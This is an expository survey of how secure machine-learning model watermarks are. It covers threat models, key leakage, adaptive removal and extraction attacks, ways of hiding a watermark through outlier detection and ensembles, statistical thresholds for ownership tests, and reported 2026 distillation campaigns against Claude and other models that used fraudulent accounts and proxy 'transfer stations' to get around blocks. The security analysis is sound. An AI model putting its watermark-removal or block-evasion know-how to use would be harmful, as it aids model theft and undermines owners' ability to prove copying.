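Kerckhoffs's principle rests on the argument that nobody can realistically keep an encryption method secret for years. Cayre and colleagues apply it to watermarking by having the evaluator play "the role of a pirate who has somehow disclosed the algorithm".

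The threat model must clearly separate the method, which the adversary is assumed to know, from the key, which is secret. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the key includes the mark, the settings, the source class (whose pictures receive the mark) and the target class (whose label the marked pictures are given). An owner who uses a mark and settings from a published example keeps much less secret than the scheme allows.

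Cayre and colleagues then ask how much the adversary can learn about the key $K$ from its observations $O_1,\dots,O_n$. They use Shannon's measure of the remaining uncertainty:

$$H(K\mid O_1,\dots,O_n)=H(K)-I(K;O_1,\dots,O_n)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty at the start, and the second is the information that has leaked. When the difference reaches zero, the adversary can work out the key. If only the source and target classes are secret, ten classes give $10\times9=90$ ordered pairs, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 90$, or about 6.5 bits. An adversary who recognises one trigger and sees its prearranged answer learns all of them. The random labels of a hundred abstract patterns amount to 332 bits, and the adversary learns only 3.3 bits from each pattern it sees answered.

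The amount that leaks depends on the kind of observation. Cayre and colleagues distinguish three classes of attack, following the terminology that Diffie and Hellman introduced for encryption:

- In a watermarked-only attack, the adversary sees marked items.
- In a known-message attack, it also knows the message hidden in each item.
- In a known-original attack, it has both the marked items and their unmarked originals.

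*A chaos-based approach for information hiding security* (Bahi and Guyeux, 2010) also lists a constant-message attack, in which the adversary knows only that all the items contain the same message. In a known-original attack, the adversary already has the original of a marked film and aims to learn the key and use it against other films. Old films, for example, were already in circulation without a watermark when studios began to mark DVDs. The journal version of this work, *Watermarking security*, shows that the leak has practical consequences, because algorithms that separate mixed signals help an adversary recover the secret patterns of one common family of image watermarks.

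These classes concern keys that mark many images, but model owners can face similar attacks. A thief with one set of marked weights is in the watermarked-only position. A customer who knows the serial number in its own copy can attempt a known-message attack. If the owner made the marked model by further training a public one, anybody can compare the two, as in a known-original attack. Lee and colleagues suggest that a judge could settle rival ownership claims by asking both sides for a working model without any watermark, which only the true owner should have. If the court shared that model with the other side, it could accidentally enable a known-original attack.

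An adversary may not need the exact key. Bas and Furon's *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* derives a watermark's "effective key length" from the probability of guessing any key equivalent to the real one. Gesny and Giboulot count how many marked images an adversary needs before its estimate of the key works better than a random guess. In their scenario, encrypting the hidden user number doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can copy the encrypted number without reading it.

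### The case for assuming less

Many real thieves probably know nothing about watermarking. Someone who leaks a customer's copy of a model, for example, may never have heard of trigger inputs. A watermark that catches such people is useful even if an expert could remove it, but an evaluation that considers only experts could lead an owner to reject it.

*Seeds Don't Lie* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the adversary knows less. Its scheme uses mistakes that result from the random seed used to start a model's training, and that extracted copies often share. The paper considers a naive attacker, who doesn't know that the model has a watermark, and an informed one, who knows this but not which inputs the owner will send or which attacks the owner has prepared for. The informed attacker extracts the model and then tries to alter the copy's behaviour, for example by pruning. Against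 both attackers, the test distinguished extracted models from independent ones with an AUC above 0.9.

"Informed" therefore means much less here than "adaptive" does elsewhere. The owner selects test inputs by running a set of attacks in advance, so an adversary that had read the paper could look for an attack unlike those the owner was likely to have run. Shams and colleagues did include extraction attacks that the owner had not run in advance, but they did not choose them to defeat the scheme.

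Lee and colleagues respond to the general argument by pointing out that any insider can leak the method. An unskilled thief can also use a skilled person's software, and Lee and colleagues planned to publish the code for their attacks. An adversary that doesn't know which scheme the owner used could try the attacks on each common scheme in turn. Since the owner can't update the watermark in a stolen copy, the method would have to stay secret for as long as the copy is worth using.

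Tests against a weak adversary can help an owner estimate how many ordinary thieves the watermark would catch, but they aren't evidence that it would withstand someone who had studied it.

### How much a guess about the key is worth

Jia and colleagues tested an entangled watermark against an adversary that knows the scheme, its settings and the mark, but not the source and target classes. The adversary guesses a pair of classes, makes trigger inputs for that pair and extracts the owner's model. While training the copy, it reverses the sign of the mixing term so that the copy learns to represent these triggers differently from the guessed target class. The table gives the percentage of the owner's triggers that still worked on the copy.

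| Data | Without the guessing attack | Wrong pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 48.81% | 22.82% | 6.34% |
| MNIST | 41.62% | 30.14% | 0.08% |

Guessing the source and target correctly practically destroys the watermark, and even a wrong guess weakens it by 26 points on the clothing images and 11 on the digits. Sixteen of the 89 wrong pairs have either the right source or the right target. These may do more damage than the others, but Jia and colleagues don't report them separately. On Speech Commands, the success rate after the attack averaged 16.81 percent and varied widely between runs.

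Jia and colleagues stress that the owner can still prove ownership after a wrong guess, using about 30 queries for the two image datasets and nearly 100 for the spoken words. The watermark is reasonably well defended against a single blind guess. An adversary that picks one pair at random has a 1 in 90 chance of being right, so on average about 22.6 percent of triggers would still work on the clothing images and 29.8 percent on the digits.

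The key is very short, though. By Bas and Furon's approach, a 1 in 90 chance of guessing it corresponds to about 6.5 bits, half as many as a four-digit PIN. The effective length could be even shorter, because a wrong guess may be good enough. If a court required 25 percent of the triggers to work, the average wrong guess on Fashion MNIST would defeat the claim.

The adversary could identify the right pair by querying the owner's model before training anything. Jia and colleagues argue that it would instead have to train a copy for every possible pair, which would take too much computation to make theft worthwhile. But the adversary already knows how to make triggers for any pair, so it could make ten for each of the 90 pairs and send all 900 to the owner's model. In Jia and colleagues' main results, that model returns the target label for about 88 percent of true triggers on Fashion MNIST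 and nearly all of them on MNIST. About nine of the ten triggers for the right pair should therefore come back with the target label, compared with few or none for most wrong pairs.

Jia and colleagues didn't test this check. It might work less well than calculated, because the scheme also adjusts the mark's position, and sometimes the picture itself, and the adversary's adjustments may not match the owner's. On CIFAR-10, where the owner's model responds to only about a quarter of the true triggers, the adversary would need more pictures per pair. But an adversary that can make triggers good enough for the attack in the table can probably make ones good enough for the check.

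The check fails if the mark is secret too, because the adversary then has far too many possible pictures to try. The experiment therefore measures how much an adversary gains from knowing the class pair when it already knows everything else, not how much it gains from knowing the scheme alone.

### Adversaries that adapt to the scheme

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested how much knowing the watermarking scheme helps an adversary, using eleven schemes and five image datasets. Both adversaries had the marked model's weights and half of a test set, but none of the owner's training data. The non-adaptive adversary knew only that the model had a watermark. The adaptive adversary also knew how the scheme makes triggers, but did not know the owner's starting images or the finished triggers.

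The adaptive adversary trains an autoencoder to turn a picture $x$ into an imitation trigger $x'$ by minimising

$$L_{\text{ae}}(x,x')+\lambda\,L_f\big(y,f(x')\big)$$

The first term makes $x'$ look like the scheme's triggers, and the second makes the stolen model $f$ give it the label $y$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Since the adversary doesn't know which labels the owner used, it repeats this for every class, which takes 3 to 12 minutes each time. It then gives the imitations different labels at random and adds them to the copy's training data.

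The table gives the percentage of the owner's triggers that still worked after non-adaptive and then adaptive extraction. It leaves out the two datasets with the most classes, on which extraction greatly reduced accuracy.

| Trigger inputs | MNIST | GTSRB (traffic signs) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures | 99.76 / 34.94 | 100 / 100 | 95.26 / 9.02 |
| Pictures with added noise | 0.21 / 0.09 | 59.19 / 6.76 | 3.60 / 4.04 |
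| Pictures with added content | 82.94 / 28.37 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 2.04 / 1.18 |
| Abstract patterns | 41.00 / 39.00 | 35.00 / 48.00 | 24.00 / 27.00 |

Knowing the scheme helped the adversary a lot against unrelated pictures on two datasets, but not at all on the third. It hardly helped against abstract patterns, probably because each pattern has its own random label, so training on imitations teaches the copy little about the owner's particular patterns. By contrast, the unrelated pictures all have the same label, and so do the noisy ones.

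Lee and colleagues found that a single label protects a watermark against non-adaptive fine-tuning, but it seems to make the adaptive attack easier. On CIFAR-10, 99.14 percent of the noise triggers survived non-adaptive fine-tuning, but only 3.78 percent survived the adaptive version. A designer who tested only against a non-adaptive adversary would choose the single label for its robustness and miss this weakness.

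Adapting to the scheme sometimes made an attack less effective. Non-adaptive fine-tuning left 0.36 percent of the added-content triggers working on the traffic signs, while the adaptive version left 53.96 percent. Lee and colleagues explain that their autoencoders were good at imitating noise but bad at imitating added content. Without the key, an adversary that knows the scheme can't measure which attack left fewer triggers working. It would have to choose between the attacks based on the quality of its imitations, which it can judge by making genuine examples of the scheme's triggers and comparing the two.

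Lee and colleagues conclude that adaptive extraction broke all eleven schemes. They count a scheme as broken if fewer than 80 percent of its triggers still work. This threshold is generous to the adversary, because an independent model matches only about 10 percent of triggers, so even a 70 percent match would be overwhelming evidence of copying. With a threshold of 10 percent, adaptive extraction defeated the watermark in 18 of the 55 marked models, and non-adaptive extraction did so in 16. Knowing the scheme was therefore decisive for some watermarks but added little to the overall count.

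In Huang and colleagues' later pruning game, the adversary's knowledge affects $a$, the rate at which pruning weakens the watermark. This rate grows as the adversary uses more rounds to estimate which neurons respond to the trigger, and shrinks as the trigger becomes more complex. The full formula also includes a remainder, the part of the watermark that survives because the adversary's knowledge of the trigger is imperfect.

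In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger was a small square in the corner, and pruning 5 percent of the neurons lowered the success rate only from 90.39 to 85.04 percent. The estimate of $a$ was about 1.25 in repeated runs on one layer, 7.28 in the most sensitive layer, and zero in several others. If the formula holds, pruning 5 percent of the neurons in the most sensitive layer would lower the success rate to about 63 percent. Knowing which layer to prune therefore matters more than pruning a few more neurons.

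Huang and colleagues also conclude that a little clean data helps the adversary substantially, but their figures don't support this. After an attack with one real picture per class, 86.16 percent of the triggers worked, compared with 85.22 percent after an attack with no real data. The watermark easily survived both attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a well-informed adversary could do.

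### What each ownership test gives away

Huang and colleagues' game gives each side one move, and they leave repeated interactions to future work. In practice, the adversary can keep learning, because every ownership test sends trigger inputs to whoever runs the copy. Jia and colleagues calculate that testing an extracted copy takes between 30 and 100 queries. The operator can log them all, along with the copy's answers.

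The operator may not recognise the triggers when they arrive, but once accused, it knows to look for them. It can then search its logs for queries that the copy answered differently from an independent model. A court case might also put some triggers on the public record. An owner who tests fifty suspect services shows the triggers to fifty companies, even if only one is running a copy.

Suppose that the key consists of a hundred abstract patterns, and the owner draws thirty at random for each test. The adversary later identifies every pattern it has seen and gives it a random label from then on. After $m$ tests, a share $0.7^m$ of the patterns remains unseen on average. If the copy otherwise gives every prearranged answer, the expected success rate in the next test is

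$$0.7^m+0.1\,(1-0.7^m)$$

The expected match rate is 41 percent after three tests, which is still strong evidence. After ten tests it is 12.5 percent, too close to the 10 percent expected of an independent model to distinguish with thirty queries. The owner could instead use thirty fresh patterns each time, which would allow three tests at full strength, with ten patterns left over. If all the triggers have the same mark, the adversary may need to recognise only one of them, and the key may be useless after a single test.

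Users can normally replace an encryption key that someone has learned, but a model's owner can't replace the watermark in a stolen copy, only in the model's next version. The scheme by Adi and colleagues offers partial protection. According to Boenisch, the owner makes a cryptographic commitment to each trigger picture and its label before training, like sealing them in an envelope, and can later prove ownership by opening only some of these commitments. The rest stay secret during a dispute, but this doesn't protect any trigger the owner has already sent to the copy.

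Anyone claiming that a watermark is secure should state how many tests the claim covers and how many triggers each test uses. They should also state whether the operator learns which queries were tests, and whether different operators can compare their logs.

The adversary can also use the test results. If the owner offered a public service for checking models, an adversary could submit its copy after each change and stop when the service no longer recognised it. Cayre and colleagues describe a similar danger for image watermarks: an adversary with access to a detector can estimate the key by trying many altered images. This takes about $n$ tries for a common type of watermark spread over $n$ numbers, and took about $n^2$ for the asymmetric schemes known in 2005.

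## What the adversary is assumed to have

At the extreme, the adversary has enough labelled photographs and computing time to train its own classifier from scratch. It can then discard the marked model and submit the new one, which has no watermark because it was trained without using the owner's model. The ownership test would be correct to treat the new model as independent. This is ordinary competition, but the security game counts it as a perfect attack.

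A claim that a watermark is secure therefore has to compare costs. Let $C_{\text{copy}}$ be what the adversary pays to obtain a copy, $C_{\text{hide}}$ what it pays to hide the copy's origin, including the value of any lost accuracy, and $C_{\text{honest}}$ the cost of training an equally good model honestly. Stealing pays only if

$$C_{\text{copy}}+C_{\text{hide}}<C_{\text{honest}}$$

The watermark should raise $C_{\text{hide}}$ until the attack takes at least as long as training a classifier from scratch. A ten-hour attack is a serious threat to a classifier that took a thousand hours to train, but pointless against one that took eight.

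### A time limit in the definition

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, had to deal with this when they defined an unremovable watermark. Their definition uses an oracle $\mathcal{O}^f$, an idealised source of labelled data that returns the correct label $f(x)$ for any meaningful input $x$. The game has three steps:

1. The owner trains a model $M$, generates a secret marking key $mk$ and a public verification key $vk$, and embeds the watermark to get $\hat M$.
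2. The adversary receives $\mathcal{O}^f$, $\hat M$ and $vk$, and produces a model $\tilde M$.
3. The adversary wins if $\tilde M$ is about as accurate as $M$ and the ownership test no longer finds the watermark.

A watermark is unremovable if every polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

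No useful watermark can meet this requirement if it is taken literally. Adi and colleagues define honest training as a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only $\mathcal{O}^f$, so the adversary can ignore $\hat M$ and run that algorithm. The resulting model would be accurate but would almost certainly fail the ownership test. If such models passed, the owner could claim models it had nothing to do with, which another of their requirements rules out.

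A time limit in a property called persistency makes the definition workable. If an attack $\mathcal{A}$ turns the marked model into an accurate model without the backdoor in time $t$, persistency requires that the same attack, given the same time, would also produce an accurate model from any other starting model $N$, such as a network with random weights. The adversary may therefore succeed only if the stolen model gave it no head start. The proof that the watermark is unremovable also limits the adversary's time.

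Adi and colleagues mention that one could instead allow the adversary unlimited computing but restrict its access to $f$, so that it has few correct labels. They chose to limit computing time because their scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are secure only against adversaries with limited time.

Persistency is a strict requirement for a real network. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports an attack that, according to the paper, proves the claim of persistency false. To do so, an attack only has to reach a clean, accurate model slightly sooner from the marked model than from some other starting point. A watermark that takes 90 percent of the honest training time to remove would therefore violate persistency just as one removed in a minute would. An owner choosing between the two needs a measure with more than two values.

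### Labelled, unlabelled and unrelated data

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues limited the adversary's access to labels instead of its computing power. They distinguished between data from the owner's own field with some correct labels, unlabelled data from that field, and labelled data from elsewhere.

Extraction mainly helps an adversary that is short of correct labels, because the owner's model does the labelling. Suppose people charge five cents to label a photograph and the owner charges a tenth of a cent per query. Labels for 500,000 photographs would cost $25,000 by hand and $500 through the interface. The adversary saves less on computing, since it still has to train a network. A general-purpose outlier detector needs no labels. With such a detector, labels are useful only if the adversary wants to answer flagged queries with its own classifier instead of at random.

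Both attacks need unlabelled data that resembles the owner's. Extraction uses it as queries, and outlier detection uses it to learn what ordinary inputs look like. Hitaj and Mancini assume that the adversary has a small set of clean pictures very close to the stolen model's training data. This is a mild assumption for an adversary who runs a service, because customers supply such pictures every day. The owner's test queries will be among them, and a hundred scattered pictures in a million hardly affect the detector. But if the hundred are very alike, they could form a dense cluster that Local Outlier Factor classifies as ordinary.

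An adversary without better data can fall back on unrelated data to extract the model, but that data is of little use for calibrating an outlier detector. A detector trained on pictures of furniture, for example, would flag customers' images of cats and ships as outliers.

Lukas and colleagues measured how much unlabelled data an adversary needs for two forms of extraction. In retraining, the adversary trains a new network from scratch on the answers of the owner's model. In transfer learning, it starts with a network already trained for another task and adjusts it using those answers. The table gives the number of pictures at which the attacks began to succeed, with the copy at most five percentage points less accurate than the original.

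| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the owner's model | 94.20% | 75.48% |
| Pictures needed for retraining | about 20,000 | at least 500,000 |
| Pictures needed for transfer learning | about 5,000 | at least 500,000 |
| Honest training time on one processor | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Time for transfer learning, as a share of that | about 40% | about 25% |

Retraining took roughly 40 percent of the full training set on both CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures) and ImageNet (just over 1.2 million). Transfer learning cut the requirement to 10 percent of the set on CIFAR-10 but saved no data on ImageNet, where its advantage over retraining disappeared once the adversary had more than 250,000 pictures. These figures come from 2021 networks. Public pretrained networks have improved since, so an adversary would probably need less data now.

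In their main tests, Lukas and colleagues gave the adversary much more than these minimums. An adversary that modified stolen weights had a third of the training data, and the owner had the other two thirds. An adversary that extracted the model had all the owner's training pictures. Szyller and colleagues did the same when they tested whether an adversary could keep a copy from learning DAWN's wrong answers. They also treated the owner's model as perfectly accurate and used a large watermark of 250 triggers, because many isolated errors are harder for a copy to learn than a few.

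These adversaries come close to the limit case, because someone who has every training picture lacks only the labels. Anyone can download the CIFAR-10 labels too, but the experiment assumes that the adversary doesn't use them. This assumption is reasonable for a company whose pictures are easy to find and hard to label, but much less so for a hospital whose scans are as confidential as the diagnoses.

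### Computing time

Lukas and colleagues call an attack fast if it takes less than 25 percent of the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch, medium if it takes between 25 and 75 percent, and slow if it takes longer. They assign these classes from the results on ImageNet, where a fast attack takes less than 25 hours and a slow one more than 75. On CIFAR-10, the same thresholds are 15 and 45 minutes on a single GPU, so a slow attack can still need very little compute.

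Extraction generally took much longer than modifying stolen weights. Knockoff was the slowest attack because it trained the copy on a larger set of photographs. The time needed also depended on the watermark. On CIFAR-10, attacks such as blurring the input pictures defeated the abstract patterns of Adi and colleagues with negligible computing. Entangled watermarks and watermarks made from unrelated pictures took the longest to defeat on both datasets.

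Transfer learning appears to need little compute in the table partly because the comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the network. If that network is public, an honest competitor can also start from it and no longer needs 100 hours to train. The adversary's remaining advantage is that it gets its labels from the owner's model. An evaluator who compares an attack with training from scratch may therefore overstate how much compute the adversary saves.

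Outlier detection, by contrast, takes little time to set up, but its filter adds computation to every answer. If it adds 14 percent, as Zhao and colleagues' reference model did, a busy service could eventually use more computation to hide the watermark than it would have used to remove it once. A threat model that limits only training time would not account for this added computation.

### Queries and accounts

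The number of queries limits extraction only when the adversary lacks the weights. Each picture needs at least one query, so retraining takes at least 20,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 500,000 for ImageNet.

Adaptive extraction can need several times as many queries as plain retraining. Lukas and colleagues designed an attack on DAWN called smooth retraining, which queries the model with several altered versions of each picture, such as crops and mirror images, and averages the answers. If DAWN gives a wrong answer to one version, it will probably answer the others correctly. Smooth retraining was the only attack that removed DAWN's watermark on CIFAR-10. With ten versions of each picture, 20,000 pictures would take 200,000 queries. A limit of 50,000 queries per customer would therefore allow plain retraining but block smooth retraining, unless the adversary opened more accounts.

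The number of accounts also matters to extraction because DAWN's wrong answers differ from customer to customer, so an adversary that spreads its queries over many accounts splits the evidence into small pieces. Outlier detection requires no account with the owner.

### Several models at once

Access to other models of similar quality helps the adversary with both attacks. The adversary can start model extraction from a pretrained network, and can use an independent model to answer queries that outlier detection flags. With several models, the adversary can also skip outlier detection and return the majority's answer.

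Hitaj and Mancini tested an adversary who holds several watermarked models and answers each query by a vote among them. They used seven classifiers of handwritten digits, each more than 99 percent accurate. Each had its own watermark of ten triggers, which were abstract patterns with random labels, and returned all ten labels when queried alone. The adversary's service returned the label with the most votes and settled ties at random. With all seven models voting, an owner could confirm on average at most 25.5 percent of its triggers. With three, the average was 34 percent.

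A short calculation shows why even three models are enough to hide most of the watermark. When an owner sends one of its triggers, its own model votes for the prearranged answer. Suppose that the other two have never seen the pattern and pick one of the ten labels at random. At least one of them agrees with the owner's model with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. All three disagree with probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, and the random choice then favours the owner a third of the time. The expected success rate is

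$$0.19+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.72)=0.43$$

The measured 34 percent is lower, perhaps because similar networks tend to misclassify a strange pattern in the same way and so outvote the marked one. With only ten triggers per owner, the difference could also be due to chance.

Hitaj and Mancini conclude that the owner can no longer make its case. That is true with ten triggers, but an owner with a hundred would have much stronger evidence, because an independent model would match 25 or more of them only about once in 77,000 tries. The evidence against the adversary is even stronger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Hitaj and Mancini put the success rate there at about 15 percent with seven models, while an independent model would match about one trigger in a thousand.

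The adversary also has to run seven models for every answer, and it gives seven owners a reason to test its service. It could avoid the extra thefts by using lawfully obtained models, but if those are as good as the stolen one, it had little reason to steal it.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic reported extraction campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude language models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees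 had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies describe requests that went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also say the Chinese government was likely aware, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence of state direction.

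China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day as baseless and without legal basis. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral, commonly used technique, says that US companies extensively distil Chinese models, and accuses Washington of double standards. It also calls the geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair. The statement contains nothing about the accounts or query counts. The three companies that Anthropic named had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six firms answered requests for comment on the advisory.

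If the accounts are broadly right, the adversary in most experiments sends far too few queries. Szyller and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both assumed about 25,000 queries. Xu, Robey and colleagues distilled language models with fewer than 10,000 prompts per dataset, while MiniMax's campaign was more than a thousand times as large. More queries don't necessarily help the adversary, though, because if every answer carries a watermark, each additional answer gives the copy another chance to learn it.

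The accused companies can also afford to train a model, since all of them develop their own. The advisory describes distillation as a way to shorten development and reduce its cost, which gives such a company a reason to copy even though the limit case suggests it has no need to. SecureWorld reports that the agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training one model misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. A company that can train a good model can still gain from copying the parts in which another company's model is better. The honest cost in the inequality is then the cost of closing that gap, which may be much harder to estimate than the cost of a whole classifier.

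The number of accounts casts doubt on watermarks that differ by customer. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. At DAWN's rate of 0.43 percent, an average account would receive about three wrong answers, while the owner needed 109 to identify one customer among a million. Use per account varied widely. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and with 500 of them, each would have sent 6,800 queries and received about 29 wrong answers. An owner could still combine the evidence if it knew which accounts belonged together. Anthropic linked some of DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised timing, but it also found a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

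Many experiments assume that the owner answers faithfully and that the adversary trains on every answer, but neither assumption looks safe. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend that providers vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning or silently send the requests to a weaker model. The agencies also say that the companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. An adversary that does this might discard some of DAWN's deliberate errors. A text watermark that doesn't reduce the quality of answers would be harder to detect this way.

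The adversary may also have trained its copy on outputs from several developers' models, or from several versions of one model. The advisory accuses most of the companies of distilling models from more than one American developer, and Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If each developer or version uses a different watermark, each watermark marks only part of the training data, which weakens its signal in the copy.

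Some of the answers may carry hardly any watermark. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to guide another model's training. A grade contains few words, so it can carry little of a watermark based on Claude's word choice, and the other model learns from text it wrote itself. Experiments in which the copy imitates the owner's answers do not cover this kind of extraction.

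It is unknown whether any watermark survived in the resulting models. Anthropic's evidence is about who sent the queries, and Anthropic had its evidence on MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. The documents also don't include the share of each model's training data that came from Claude. The adversary's budget may shrink too, because providers can learn to block such traffic. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

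The campaigns provide even less evidence about outlier detection, because they concern how companies obtained answers, not how they run the finished models. Outlier detection hardly matters for some of those models, because several of the accused companies have published their models' weights. The original model's owner can download those weights and run the ownership test without any filter.

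## What counts as success for the adversary and for the owner

Jia and colleagues count their Local Outlier Factor test as a success for the owner because the filter, though it caught nearly every trigger input, lowered the copy's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points. Lukas and colleagues would also count it as a success for the owner, since they call an attack successful only if the copy loses at most five points. If the limit were ten points, the same result would count as a failure of the watermark.

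### How much loss an adversary will accept

For some watermarks the exact limit on accuracy loss hardly matters. Lukas and colleagues could defeat every watermark they tested on CIFAR-10 while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet the loss was three points for entangled watermarks and at most two for the rest, so every watermark fails under any limit of three points or more. In *ClearMark* (2023), by contrast, removing the watermark, a picture that the owner recovers from the model, lowered accuracy by at least 10 percent, while the paper describes a drop of about 3.5 percent as usually acceptable. The picture was still clear evidence after a drop of 14.8 percent. The choice of limit determines the result in the cases in between, such as the 7-point filter.

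The same drop in accuracy also matters more for some models than for others. Losing five percentage points nearly doubles the errors of a CIFAR-10 classifier that starts at 94.20 percent accuracy, but adds only a fifth to the errors of an ImageNet classifier that starts at 75.48 percent. A handwritten-digit classifier that starts at 98.9 percent would make more than five times as many errors, so few customers would want it.

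*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) treats lost usefulness as part of the adversary's budget, alongside training cost, data and knowledge, because the adversary needs a useful model to make a profit. This suggests a way to justify a limit. Leaving other costs aside, an adversary should accept any loss that keeps the copy better than the best model it could get without stealing:

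$$\text{tolerated loss}=\text{accuracy of the stolen model}-\text{accuracy of the best honest alternative}$$

Results on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how much accuracy an adversary should be willing to lose. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on one of two separate parts of the dataset and reached 89.3 percent accuracy. Lukas and colleagues trained the same type of network on the full training set and reached 94.20 percent. An adversary with as much labelled data as Liu and colleagues used could therefore get within about five points of the full-data model without stealing it, so a five-point limit on the loss suits that adversary well. An adversary with far less labelled data would do worse alone and should accept a larger loss. If a free public model is only one point less accurate than the stolen one, the adversary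 should accept a loss of less than one point.

*WoE Wrote It?* plots how often the ownership test still works against the accuracy the copy has lost, and marks the loss from an ordinary, harmless fine-tune for comparison. An adversary who plans to fine-tune the model for its own customers would presumably accept at least that much loss. Such a curve is more useful than a single verdict because readers can apply their own limit on accuracy loss.

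### The ownership test as a statistical test

The other half of the success criterion is the threshold for the watermark success rate. To set it, the owner starts from a null hypothesis: the suspect model is independent and gives the prearranged answer to each trigger input with some small probability $p_0$. If the owner sends $n$ triggers, the probability of at least $k$ matches under this hypothesis is

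$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

The false-match rate is the probability that an unrelated model matches at least $k$ of the owner's patterns by chance. The owner picks the smallest $k$ that brings this rate below an agreed level, which is 5 percent for "95 percent confidence". For a hundred abstract patterns with labels drawn at random from ten, the owner needs 16 matches for 95 percent confidence and 28 to bring the rate below one in a million. A copy that matches 20 patterns therefore counts as watermarked at the 5 percent level but not at the one-in-a-million level.

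The stricter standard for false matches matters to an owner who tests many models. At a false-match rate of 5 percent, an owner who tests fifty unrelated models has a 92 percent chance of falsely accusing at least one. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-in-a-million standard to image generators that have no watermark. The owner keeps some of its training pictures secret, for example 5,000, and counts how many of them the suspect model reconstructs suspiciously well. If an independent model does this for one picture in a thousand ($p_0 = 0.001$), it should score about 5, and a score of 20 is enough for an accusation. But if the true rate were five in a thousand, an independent model would average 25 and the test would usually accuse it, so a tiny false-match rate is only as trustworthy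 as the value of $p_0$ used to calculate it.

The null hypothesis also determines what counts as a copy. Jiang and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on 50,000 pictures generated by the owner's model, and their test classified the new model as independent. That result is acceptable under their threat model, which excludes retraining from scratch, but an owner worried about distillation would consider it a missed copy.

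### Where the threshold comes from

When the owner draws each label at random from ten, $p_0$ is one tenth whatever the suspect model predicts. Lukas and colleagues estimated thresholds by experiment, because none of the papers they surveyed gave a way to set them. For each scheme, they made 100 keys of 100 triggers or bits each and tested them on unmarked models, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a bell curve to the match rates and set the threshold at the rate an unmarked model would exceed 5 percent of the time. For randomly labelled abstract patterns on CIFAR-10, this gave a threshold of 15.04 percent, close to the 14.9 percent calculated directly from $p_0=0.1$.

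The calculation is less safe when all triggers have the same label, as in the entangled watermark. Jia and colleagues assume that an independent model gives that label no more often than chance, and they often saw much lower rates. Lukas and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 threshold of 5.18 percent for this scheme, which is consistent with that assumption. On ImageNet, however, their threshold was 16.38 percent, while chance is 0.1 percent. An owner who compared a suspect model with chance would treat a match rate of 10 percent as overwhelming evidence, even though it is below the threshold set from unmarked models. The ImageNet threshold may be so high because Lukas and colleagues chose the two most similar classes as source and target, and ImageNet contains many classes that are hard to tell apart.

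An unmarked model can assign some labels far more often than others. *ChainMarks* (2025) describes a watermark whose triggers are random-looking inputs generated from a secret key. Choi, Wang and colleagues sent ten million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which put 99.62 percent of them in one class and none in five of the ten classes. They calculate from such frequencies that 14 matches out of 100 are enough to bring the false-match rate below one in ten million.

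That calculation assumes ten of the hundred prearranged labels name the favoured class. If the labels are random, there is a 12 percent chance that 14 or more of them do, and an independent model with the same preference would match nearly all of those. The owner should therefore calculate the threshold from its actual list of labels.

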